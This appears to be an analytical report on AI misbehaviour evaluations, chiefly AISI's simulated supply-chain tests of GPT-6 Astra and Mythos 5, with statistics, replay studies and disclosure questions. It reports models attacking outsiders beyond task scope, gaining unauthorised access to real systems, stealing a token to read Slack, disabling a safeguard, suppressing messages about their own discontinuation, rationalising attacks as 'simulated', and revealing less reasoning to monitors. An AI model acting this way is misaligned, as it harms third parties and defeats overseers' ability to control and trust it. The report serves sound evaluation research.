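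Steering the model away from awareness left its score almost unchanged. The model had rarely mentioned evaluation before steering, so there may have been little awareness to remove. With another model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering in either direction lowered the score, from 33.2% to 22.4% in one direction and to 27.0% in the other. Since opposite changes had the same effect, the steering itself may be disturbing the model. The paper also cautions that this model's results varied a lot.

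A simpler method is to tell the model that it isn't being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examined this with a model built to produce a particular marker when it was being evaluated, so that researchers could detect awareness it didn't express in words. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also evaluate a model that is already in use. Both statements worked better than steering. They may work less well on a frontier model whose training data describes the method, so testers would still need to check their effect.

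Researchers can also accidentally change a model's awareness of being tested when they change something else about it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, appeared better at noticing signs of evaluation. This awareness may therefore come partly from a habit of working out what people expect. Training that habit into a model could improve its test results without improving how it behaves when nobody seems to expect anything in particular.

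### The objection that nobody was real

Astra's 89% invites the objection that its simulated attacks are no guide to its behaviour in real use. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Astra stated that its surroundings were simulated.
2. It believed what it stated.
3. It attacked because it believed this.
4. In real use, it would recognise real people as real.
5. Its simulated attacks are therefore no evidence about real use.

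Astra plainly made the statements. It attempted delivery in 32% of runs and didn't call its tool results fabricated in only 11%, so at least 21% of runs must have included both an attempt and a statement. The same argument hardly applies to Mythos 5. It attempted delivery in 60% of runs and called its tool results fabricated in fewer than 10%, so it must have attacked in about half of all runs without making such a statement. (AISI took the two Mythos 5 rates from different runs of the same scenarios, so this figure is approximate.)

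It is less clear that Astra believed what it wrote. It often described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked a target it had earlier called probably real. In 99% of the runs in which it attacked, it also reasoned about possible real-world consequences. Some of its evidence was false. It called a file's hash suspicious, claiming it had 63 characters instead of 64, but AISI's researchers counted 64.

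Souly and colleagues therefore think Astra may have been using the simulation to justify an attack it would have attempted anyway. But the surroundings were in fact simulated, and some of the faults Astra found were real. Since it was right in most runs, it was not obviously making excuses.

Nobody has shown how much the belief contributed to Astra's attacks. The two models in Anthropic's experiments responded so differently to evidence about whether their situation was real that we can't reliably infer Astra's behavior from either one. AISI's reconstruction of the July incident doesn't answer the question either, because its main analysis excludes Astra.

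The claim that Astra would recognise real people is the weakest part of the argument. In the July incident, Mythos 5 misjudged a real developer. Anthropic's internal model tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed that stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. OpenAI has found similar statements in a small share of its internal traffic. If models also believe that real surroundings are simulated, the belief that makes them attack in a test could make them attack real people.

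However, the attacks on real people happened during hacking exercises, where a model has good reason to expect a simulation, so they are much weaker evidence that an agent would mistake real customers in a company's billing system for fictional ones.

AISI also replies that the attacks broke the task's rules whether or not the people in it were real. This matters because employers set limits to control costs, protect data and obey the law, and they need an agent to keep to those limits even when it thinks an action is harmless. The clearest evidence that Astra doesn't always do this is that it occasionally attacked even after AISI had forbidden everything not listed as in scope. But breaking rules in what a model believes is a simulation doesn't show that it would knowingly hurt people.

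The argument is therefore a good reason not to treat 30% as a forecast for real use, but it doesn't justify ignoring the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. Astra's reasoning often included a similar principle, that it should treat the effects of its actions as real despite its doubts, but it sometimes then attacked anyway.

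## From a simulated rate to a rate in real use

A company could not use Astra's attack rate of about 30% to predict how many of its own jobs will end in an attack on strangers, even if Astra had never doubted that its surroundings were real. AISI put the model in a tempting situation in every run and switched off the filters that might have stopped it. In real use, the situation may hardly ever arise, the filters are normally on, and some attacks fail.

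It helps to write the chance of harm in one real task as a product:

P(harm) = P(situation) × P(bad action) × P(safeguards fail) × P(success)

Each probability is calculated given that the events to its left have already happened. For instance, P(bad action) is how often the model acts badly once the situation has arisen. A simulated propensity test estimates only P(bad action), and only under the conditions the testers chose.

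All the values in the following example are invented, although 0.3 is close to Astra's simulated rate. They show what happens over 100 million tasks:

| Step | Invented value | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| The situation arises | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 tasks |
| The agent acts badly | 0.3 | 300 attempts |
| The safeguards fail | 0.05 | 15 unblocked attempts |
| The attempt succeeds | 0.2 | 3 successful attacks |

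If the situation arose in 1 task in 10,000, there would be 150 unblocked attempts instead of 15, and if it arose in 1 in a million, there would be one or two. The difference between Astra's two published rates, 29% and 32%, matters much less, changing the result only from 14.5 to 16. The largest uncertainty is how often ordinary work puts an agent in this situation, which the supply-chain test was not meant to measure and neither of AISI's reports on it estimates.

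The factors are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. AISI's main rate counts runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code. A run that got stuck at a simulated CAPTCHA therefore counts as no attack, even if the model had done all it could to attack, so some failures that belong under P(success) have already lowered the 30%. The cyber classifiers were off, so P(safeguards fail) was effectively 1 for those filters. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but they don't estimate how much.

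A company also cannot take the 0.05 from a general test of its filters. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-event monitor would probably have missed one of the Mythos 5 incidents. The reasoning that leads a model to attack may also get the attack past a monitor. If so, safeguards fail more often against these attacks than in an average test.

The product covers only one kind of situation, so the total risk is the sum of the products for all of them. If an agent comes across somebody's password in 1 task in 200 and uses it without permission in 1% of those cases, 100 million tasks would produce 5,000 unauthorised uses before any safeguards, compared with 300 attempted attacks in the example above. A low rate in a common situation can produce more incidents than a high rate in a rare one, though the incidents may be much less serious.

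### How much 300 or 500 runs can tell

Opus 5.5 made no delivery attempt in 300 runs of the supply-chain test. If the runs were independent and its true rate were p, the chance of seeing no attempts would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 1%, so a rate much above 1% would be hard to reconcile with the result. One pass through the 297 scenarios of AISI's April sabotage evaluation without any sabotage would give almost the same limit.

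The runs probably aren't independent, meaning that even given the overall rate, the outcome of one helps predict the outcome of another. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, AISI ran the same 100 scenarios three times each for Opus 5.5 and Astra, and five times each for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5. A scenario that offers an obvious outside project to attack will tend to offer it in every run, so its runs are likely to have similar outcomes. Five runs of each of 100 scenarios therefore probably give less information about the overall rate than one run of each of 500 scenarios would.

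Statisticians allow for this with an effective number of runs:

effective runs = runs ÷ (1 + (repeats − 1) × r)

r measures how alike the repeats of a scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (always the same outcome). With five repeats of each scenario and r = 0.5, AISI's 500 runs give about as much information as 167 independent runs. AISI doesn't report r, so 0.5 is illustrative. The table gives approximate 95% ranges for the true rate, and upper limits where the model never attempted delivery.

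| Model | Observed rate | Scenarios × repeats | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 100 × 5 | 56–64% | 53–67% | 50–70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 100 × 3 | 27–37% | 25–39% | 23–41% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100 × 3 | up to 1% | up to 2% | up to 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 100 × 5 | up to 0.6% | up to 1.8% | up to 3% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and Astra remains even with the widest ranges. The apparent advantage of 500 clean runs over 300 disappears if repeats of a scenario always give the same result, because both models then have only 100 separate results. Repeats still help show whether a model reacts to a given scenario the same way each time or attacks more or less at random. But 500 separate scenarios would have been better for estimating an overall rate.

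Even the widest of these ranges applies only to the kind of scenario that AISI wrote. If Opus 5.5 went through another 10,000 of them without attacking anyone, the upper limit would fall to about 0.03%, but it would still apply only to difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed. A hospital could learn little from it about whether the same model might alter a patient's record to close an overdue task.

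### Scenarios chosen to provoke

AISI's researchers also asked for scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour, rather than drawing the 100 at random from the hacking exercises that agents meet in real life. This makes sense when a behaviour is rare, because a random sample might contain no examples to study. But the resulting percentage is an average over the test scenarios only.

The choice of scenarios can greatly change the measured rate. Astra attempted delivery in 52% of runs on the ten scenarios that had most often led it out of scope in early testing, compared with roughly 30% across the whole set. If AISI had picked the ten mildest scenarios instead, it would presumably have published a much lower rate for the same model.

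Selection can also distort comparisons between models. AISI chose those ten scenarios because of how Astra behaved, so ranking Astra against Sol on those scenarios alone would be unfair to Astra. Souly and colleagues selected the separate set of scenarios without compaction messages for high rates in Sol, which would bias a ranking against Sol. The comparison across all 100 scenarios is less affected by selection, although the prompt that produced them drew on incidents involving particular models.

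OpenAI's tests have the same limitation. OpenAI says it picked the hardest hacking problems for its honeypot test, and that for another test it chose coding tasks to bring out dishonesty. It doesn't expect the rate of dishonesty on those coding tasks to match the rate in real use.

### How far a rate moves with its conditions

In April 2026, AISI published *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study of what makes models more or less likely to do things nobody has approved. It uses more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one, an assistant sorts Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, an employee asks for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the assistant can fail to send it.

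The researchers varied 12 features of these settings independently and at random. Six were strategic, meaning that they affected whether misbehaviour would help the model achieve something. These included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six did not affect this, and included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and the wording of instructions about acting independently.

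The study measures effects as changes in the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At a rate of 30%, the odds are 3 to 7. Doubling them gives 6 to 7, or a rate of about 46%, and halving them gives about 18%. A change from 1% to 2% also roughly doubles the odds, so on this measure it is about the same size of effect as a change from 33% to 50%.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict of goals, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. The strategic and non-strategic features explained behaviour about equally well. Even if a test involves the same threats and incentives as a workplace, differences in the wording of the instructions may therefore still account for much of the gap between the rate in the test and the rate in the workplace.

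More capable models were more sensitive to conflicts of goals, though models varied considerably. If the trend continues, a rate measured in a test without such a conflict will become a less accurate predictor of the rate in work that involves one.

AISI's sentence about scope cut the odds of a delivery attempt by a factor of about 12 on the ten provocative scenarios. If it had the same effect on the odds across the full set, the rate would fall from roughly 30% to between 3% and 4%. Two companies using the same model for similar work could therefore have very different rates because one wrote a clearer brief.

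OpenAI found a similar effect in simulated office work, where models could leak data or make unauthorised purchases. Without OpenAI's policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the policy, which is the default for users, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate fell from more than five times Astra's to less than three times, so even the ratio between two models depends on the instructions.

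*Propensity Inference* also shows why its researchers preferred to study changes in behaviour instead of overall rates. The first versions of their settings typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they had to rework the settings until some appeared. If a tester tries twenty versions of the Slack scenario and keeps the only one in which the model suppressed the message, that result is partly luck. When the tester then removes the threat to the model and runs the scenario again, the behaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat had no effect, so the drop would not show that the model was protecting itself. The researchers call this circular analysis. To reduce the problem, they tested each revision on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

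A high rate in a single setting can also have more than one explanation. A model that resists shutdown may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the testers may have found a prompt that could push it into almost any behavior. These explanations lead to different forecasts of how the model will behave in real use. Testers can begin to tell them apart by removing the threat of shutdown and seeing what changes.

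The study gives good reason to expect a rate to change when the conditions change, but it can't show how much to adjust the supply-chain results. Its settings were also simulated, several were variations on one scenario, and Järviniemi and colleagues describe much of the behaviour as relatively benign. The size of the change has to be measured in the new conditions.

### Anthropic's search through 141,006 test runs

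Some developers have published counts from their own records, which reflect both how often the situation arises and what the model does in it. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

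That is one run in 23,501, far below any of the simulated rates for Astra or Mythos 5. The figures are compatible because AISI's scenarios start after the obvious routes have failed and with the internet apparently within reach. Most of Anthropic's runs presumably never reached that point. The count also depends on whether the attacks worked, so it combines P(situation), P(bad action) and P(success). It excludes most of the effect of safeguards, because the models ran without the filters and monitoring that customers' versions have.

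These were hacking exercises, so the count isn't a rate for ordinary use either. The instructions falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, and that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened. If so, the rate among customers would be lower, but the post gives no test results for the safeguards.

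Four of the six runs came from one exercise, in which the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. In all four, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on. The post doesn't give how many times Anthropic ran that exercise. Four runs out of five would be alarming evidence about Opus 4.7, much more so than four out of 5,000.

The search was designed to find unauthorised access, so it will have missed attempts that a password or an alert maintainer stopped, even though AISI's test would count them as bad actions. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, so it must have relied heavily on automated screening, which can overlook cases. Anthropic's September analysis covers four incidents, so the three found in this review are not the total for all its testing.

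Victims' complaints won't reliably fill the gaps. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations when it published the post, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In one incident, a model had extracted login details and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. If an owner can miss an intrusion like that, a company can infer little about its agents' behaviour from a lack of complaints.

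### OpenAI's replay of real coding work

One OpenAI method starts from real tasks and doesn't need scenarios written to tempt the model. OpenAI takes records of its staff using Codex, its coding agent, removes the last turn, and has a new model produce that turn instead. A language model supplies the tool results, and can run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace to make them accurate. An automated monitor then grades what the new model did.

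For the Astra system card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with both Astra and Sol:

| Result | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 34 (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Reasoning showed evaluation awareness | 9.6% | 2.8% |

Severity 3 means something that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra rewrote a safeguard so that unreviewed code could go to customers. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the highest level.

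If the flags are independent, the gap between 34 and 73 is unlikely to be due to chance, and Astra's true rate is probably between 30% and 70% lower than Sol's. However, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for login details, so at least one kind of behaviour may have got worse despite the overall improvement.

The monitor is a more serious problem. OpenAI says it judged misalignment from the models' chains of thought, but the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from Astra revealing less. The card doesn't report how many serious cases the monitor missed for either model.

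Replaying only the last turn also leaves out behaviour that develops over many hours. Astra continued from a history that another model may have produced, so the replay can't show whether Astra would have reached the same position on its own. The tasks came from OpenAI's employees, who may give their agents clearer instructions or more access than customers do, so OpenAI regards the results mainly as evidence about internal use.

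The replay was fairly realistic. When a judge model was given a real record and one replayed with Astra, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Excluding tasks in which either model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness made little difference, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3.

In the original records, 0.76% showed evaluation awareness. Several models had produced those records, so the jump to 9.6% might mean that the replay looked artificial or that Astra is more suspicious than those models. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite a figure of 0.76%, from a later OpenAI document on GPT-6.1 Sol, but call it simulation awareness. The difference matters because suspecting a test and believing that nobody is real may have opposite effects on a model's behavior. Under the Astra card's definition, the 0.76% shows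 that models sometimes suspect a test during real work. It doesn't measure how often they mistake real people for fictional ones, and it excludes suspicions they didn't write down.

Unlike most simulated tests, this method has been checked against later use. Before deploying GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered predictions of how often the model would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a forecast from deliberately difficult prompts. This is encouraging for common behaviours in conversation. Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends so heavily on the files and services around them, and very rare behaviours would hardly appear in the replayed sample.

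### Why OpenAI and AISI rank Astra differently

OpenAI and AISI agree about the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more inclined to go beyond what the user intended, and in AISI's test Sol attempted delivery in 7% of runs while GPT-5.5 never did. They disagree about Astra, which OpenAI calls better aligned than Sol but which AISI found attacked far more often.

The frequency of the situation can explain much of this. At the invented rate of 1 in 100,000, OpenAI's 54,218 tasks would contain an average of about 0.5 situations like AISI's, with a 58% chance of containing none. The replay could therefore correctly show that Astra overreaches less in everyday coding, even if it included no opportunity for the behaviour that AISI measured.

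Which model is safer overall then depends on how harmful each outcome is. Based on the replay, choosing Astra over Sol would avoid about 720 serious flags per million coding tasks. With the same invented rate of 1 in 100,000, Astra would attempt between two and three more supply-chain attacks per million tasks than Sol, before any safeguards. Sol would be the better choice only if each of those extra attempts did more harm than about 300 of the flagged actions. This is possible, because a back door in software that thousands of companies install could do far more harm than a leaked Slack message. The answer also depends on the assumed rate.

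OpenAI's honeypot test is harder to reconcile with AISI's result, because both put the model in a hacking exercise that it mostly can't solve. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits services in 55.4% of OpenAI's runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says that it didn't build training exercises to match this test, but that it does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. That training may not carry over to strangers on the internet, or Astra may have attacked more in AISI's test because it thought the strangers were invented.

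OpenAI says the two services it planted provide limited evidence about other tasks. AISI and OpenAI could investigate the disagreement by putting both temptations into one exercise, with a vulnerable scoring server on the network and an outside project within reach. If Astra left the server alone and attacked the project, the disagreement would come from what the model treats as off limits. If it attacked neither, some other feature of AISI's simulation must have contributed to the 30%.

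### Mythos 5 in simulation and on the real internet

Mythos 5 is the only model for which AISI has published both a simulated rate and a nonzero misconduct rate from a substantial number of runs on the real internet. It attempted delivery in 60% of 500 simulated runs, and it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 real-internet runs in July 2026 (21%).

The July figure counts any unsanctioned action, including minor ones, while the simulated figure counts only attempts to deliver malicious code, so comparing them does not show that the simulation exaggerates the danger by a factor of three. If the supply-chain attack that AISI analysed was the only one in the 43 runs, the comparable July rate is about 2%, though so small a sample is consistent with a rate of up to about 12%.

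A large gap between the two rates would be unsurprising even if the simulation were perfectly realistic, because every simulated run began after a long series of failures. In July the agents started with a challenge still to solve, and some may never have reached the point where attacking an outsider looked useful. The July rate therefore depends on P(situation), the probability of reaching that point, which the simulation fixes at 1. To compare the two rates directly, someone would first have to count from the transcripts how many July runs reached that point.

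The 21% is itself uncertain. Even if the runs had been independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%, and the July runs affected one another.

The comparison supports two modest conclusions. Mythos 5's misconduct also occurred outside simulations, and the model went out of scope more often than Sol in both settings. The second conclusion depends on a single Sol run in July, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference is.

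AISI also modelled the simulated scenarios partly on the July incident, so the match between the two isn't a successful prediction. AISI could run a stronger test by publishing simulated rates for a new model and then comparing them with records of the model's later use, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4.

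## What is published, and who can check it

To compare a simulated rate with a model's later behaviour, a reader needs to know the rate and the test conditions that produced it. For GPT-6 Astra, these details came out over 25 days in September 2026, in several versions that could give readers quite different impressions.

### From the institute to the press

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a system card that included a summary of AISI's tests. AISI must have given OpenAI its results before then, but what it sent is not public, so readers can't tell what the summary left out. AISI published a blog post and a technical report on 28 September, and press coverage followed the next day.

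| Version | Date | Simulation | Cyber classifiers | Comparison with earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card, section on AISI's alignment tests | 3 September | Mentioned, with its possible effect on the result | Not mentioned | None |
| UK AISI's blog post, title and one-line summary | 28 September | Mentioned in both | Not mentioned | More attack activity than previous OpenAI models |
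| Technical report by Souly and colleagues | 28 September | Named as the main potential limitation | Off | Higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 |
| Help Net Security | 29 September | Mentioned | Off | Rates for all three models |

The system card's most important omission is a comparison of how often Astra and its predecessor, Sol, attacked outsiders in simulation. Its opening overview calls Astra better aligned than Sol and leaves out AISI's finding. The section on AISI's tests, much further down, gives no attack rate for Sol. A customer who read the whole card on launch day would have learned that Astra sometimes attacked outsiders in simulation, but not that it did so more often than Sol. AISI may not have had the comparison ready by then.

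The card's other omission made Astra look worse. That section did not mention that AISI had switched off filters that would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The section also includes a frank warning that the results would be much weaker evidence if Astra attacked only when it correctly reasoned that its targets were simulated.

OpenAI edited the card on 9, 22 and 29 September, but the card's change log for those dates lists no change to AISI's results. The card therefore still gave the early attack rate after AISI had published a higher one.

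Help Net Security included the main caveats in its article but said in the headline that Astra had attacked "despite being told not to". That description best fits the 4 attacks in the 49 runs where AISI had explicitly ruled out everything not listed as in scope. The article's 29.2% figure comes from runs with the original instructions, which didn't mention the public internet. Readers who saw both the headline and the figure could easily conclude that Astra defied an explicit ban in almost three runs out of ten.

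### What outsiders cannot see

AISI had access to Astra's full chain of thought, but users of the ordinary interface get summaries of it at best. According to OpenAI's card, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated hacking runs during AISI's tests. An outside team could therefore see what Astra did but would have much less evidence about why.

The technical report includes excerpts from Astra's reasoning. A language model extracted passages, and AISI's researchers picked the excerpts from these by hand. The excerpts show that Astra sometimes reasoned in these ways. To know how often it did, readers have to trust AISI's judge models and the staff who checked them.

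Souly and colleagues also published the starting positions of five randomly chosen runs, including the instructions, the tools and the compaction message. Random selection is fairer than choosing the most convincing examples, but five is a small sample from 100 scenarios. If ten contained a hint that encouraged an attack, a random sample of five would include none of them about 58% of the time. But publishing all the scenarios could spoil the test, because developers might train later models on them, even by accident.

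In their paper on the July 2026 incident, Järviniemi and colleagues replaced the names of people, projects and the cyber range with placeholders. This protects the developers whom Mythos 5 attacked. But readers can't look up the maintainer's profile to judge whether the model had any reason to think the maintainer was fictional. They can at least dispute the researchers' reasoning, because the paper lists all 15 types of justification the researchers considered invalid and explains why.

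AISI also often tests versions of models that customers can't buy. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that neither Mythos 5 nor Sol was commercially available in the configuration used in July. So if a customer's copy of Astra refuses to carry out an attack, that doesn't show AISI was wrong.

### What another team could repeat

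Anyone can download Petri and Inspect, and the Astra report contains enough detail for another team to build a similar test. It names the main auditor model and gives the turn limit, the automated reply and the exact sentence that AISI added about scope. A university group could start from the published examples, write more scenarios, and run them with and without that sentence. With an open-weight model, the group could read the whole chain of thought and wouldn't need a developer to switch off any filters.

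The group couldn't reproduce the 29.2% because it would lack AISI's internal version of Petri, the instructions for the judges, an unfiltered copy of Astra and most of the scenarios. If it got 10% instead, any of these missing pieces might be the reason.

The group could try to measure how often Astra attacks with its normal filters on, which would be more useful to customers than an exact repeat. But OpenAI may restrict or suspend accounts that its systems flag for risky cybersecurity activity, so the group would probably need the company's permission even for this.

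Cost is a smaller obstacle to checking these results than access. Help Net Security reports that the median cost per solve on the Zero Energy range was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Many research groups could afford dozens of attempts at that price, but they don't have the range or models with the safeguards disabled.

AISI could publish the number of attacks in each of the 100 scenarios without revealing the scenarios themselves. Outsiders could then work out how similar the repeated runs were, and therefore how precise the overall rate is.

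### Voluntary access and independence

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so the developer decides whether to share it, when, and in what form. One objection is that a tester in this position can't be fully independent. A company can also leave the institute out, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing in September 2026.

A developer can also limit a test by allowing little time or withholding information. AISI didn't complete its planned agentic tests of how easily Astra can be monitored, and OpenAI acknowledges in its card that limited testing time reduced the depth of the analysis. Apollo Research, a private tester that also depends on developers for access, had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two of them. It couldn't read Sol's chain of thought at all, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when measuring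 how often the models mentioned being evaluated.

An institute that wants early access to a company's next model has a reason not to embarrass that company. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened or withheld a finding for this reason, but such evidence would be unlikely even if it had.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, examines six arrangements for governing AI, including AISI. One of his tests is whether an overseer can observe conduct, require a justification for it before a competent body, and impose consequences. AISI's reports help with observing conduct, but AISI can't make a developer answer them or penalise one that ignores them. Rost also argues that disclosure is a weaker remedy when the AI system can detect and game its own evaluation. Even a complete set of transcripts wouldn't settle how Astra would have behaved if it had believed its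 targets were real. Rost acknowledges that his ratings are one analyst's judgements and that six cases can't establish causes.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in December 2025 that working directly with developers allows testers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before systems are widely used, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The Astra test partly supports him, because AISI had access that no ordinary customer could have bought. But his argument doesn't address who controls that access. A legal right to it could bring the same benefits without making the institute depend on a company's goodwill.

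AISI's publications are a better answer to the charge that it protects its suppliers, because they include findings that an institute mainly concerned with keeping developers happy would be unlikely to publish. The institute has reported simulated attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, cheating by all five models in one study, and a serious failure in its own security. Computer Weekly also reports AISI's finding that the safeguards of every system the institute had tested could be bypassed in some way.

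However, nobody outside AISI can count the tests it has not published. Ten unflattering reports would be reassuring if AISI had found ten problems, but much less reassuring if it had found forty and published the mildest. Medical research has a similar problem, which is why many countries require researchers to register clinical trials. If the institutes kept a public list of the tests they had started, even without results, readers could see how many never led to a publication.

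### Outside review in 2026

The July incident received more outside scrutiny than the Astra test. AISI and Anthropic agreed to let a few researchers at both organisations analyse the unredacted transcripts, and to let a larger group see versions without sensitive information. Järviniemi and colleagues based all their results on the unredacted versions.

This arrangement protected the people Mythos 5 had attacked, but it left most of the checking to the institute that ran the test and the company that made the model. AISI was also giving the transcripts to METR, which could provide a more independent view, but the November paper contains none of METR's findings.

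OpenAI also published an account of Sol's part in the July incident. The account helps show how OpenAI understood the test's rules, but it only weakly confirms what happened because OpenAI attributes its description of Sol's actions to AISI's findings.

The Astra report describes no outside review of its transcripts. For Zero Energy, the security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. Their involvement makes the range more credible as an imitation of a well-defended network, but it isn't a check on how AISI counted the results.

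Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of pre-release testing, but access changed during the autumn. By November, AISI had tested the model in its supply-chain simulations with the classifiers off and the full chain of thought available. Anthropic presumably provided this access. The results were useful to people deciding how to use Mythos 5.1 but came too late to affect the decision to release it.

### Decisions the findings have affected

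Security testing by CAISI, the American institute, had the clearest effect on a product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

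CAISI initially thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but when it combined them with an agent hijacking attack, the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI cites the case as an example of security improvements that came from working with the institutes. Engineers can often repair a specific flaw once they know about it, but a tendency to attack strangers in difficult situations may have no single fault to repair.

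In response to AISI's Zero Energy result, the NCSC's Peter Haigh urged organisations to identify and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to take offline any old systems they couldn't monitor or patch, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Haigh acknowledged that the advice wasn't new, only more urgent. The July incident also led AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic to tighten their arrangements for testing.

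There is no similar public evidence that a simulated propensity test has changed a decision to release a model. OpenAI released Astra despite AISI's finding. In the system card, OpenAI says that its own alignment evaluations made it confident about deploying the model even though it is difficult to monitor. OpenAI's leadership also used a fuller internal report on safeguards to make the decision, but OpenAI has published only a summary. Outsiders can't tell whether AISI's results influenced the safeguards or the discussion behind them.

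The link between AISI's test and OpenAI's decision to shelve its next model is also only presumed. Punto Informatico described the test, warned that existing protections might not be enough for future models, and wrote that OpenAI had suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for precisely this reason, but it gave no source for that claim. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model after internal safety tests. OpenAI had known AISI's early results for GPT-6 Astra for several weeks by then, so they could have contributed to the decision, but the AISI report doesn't cover GPT-6.1. Confirming a connection would require OpenAI to disclose which tests it relied on.
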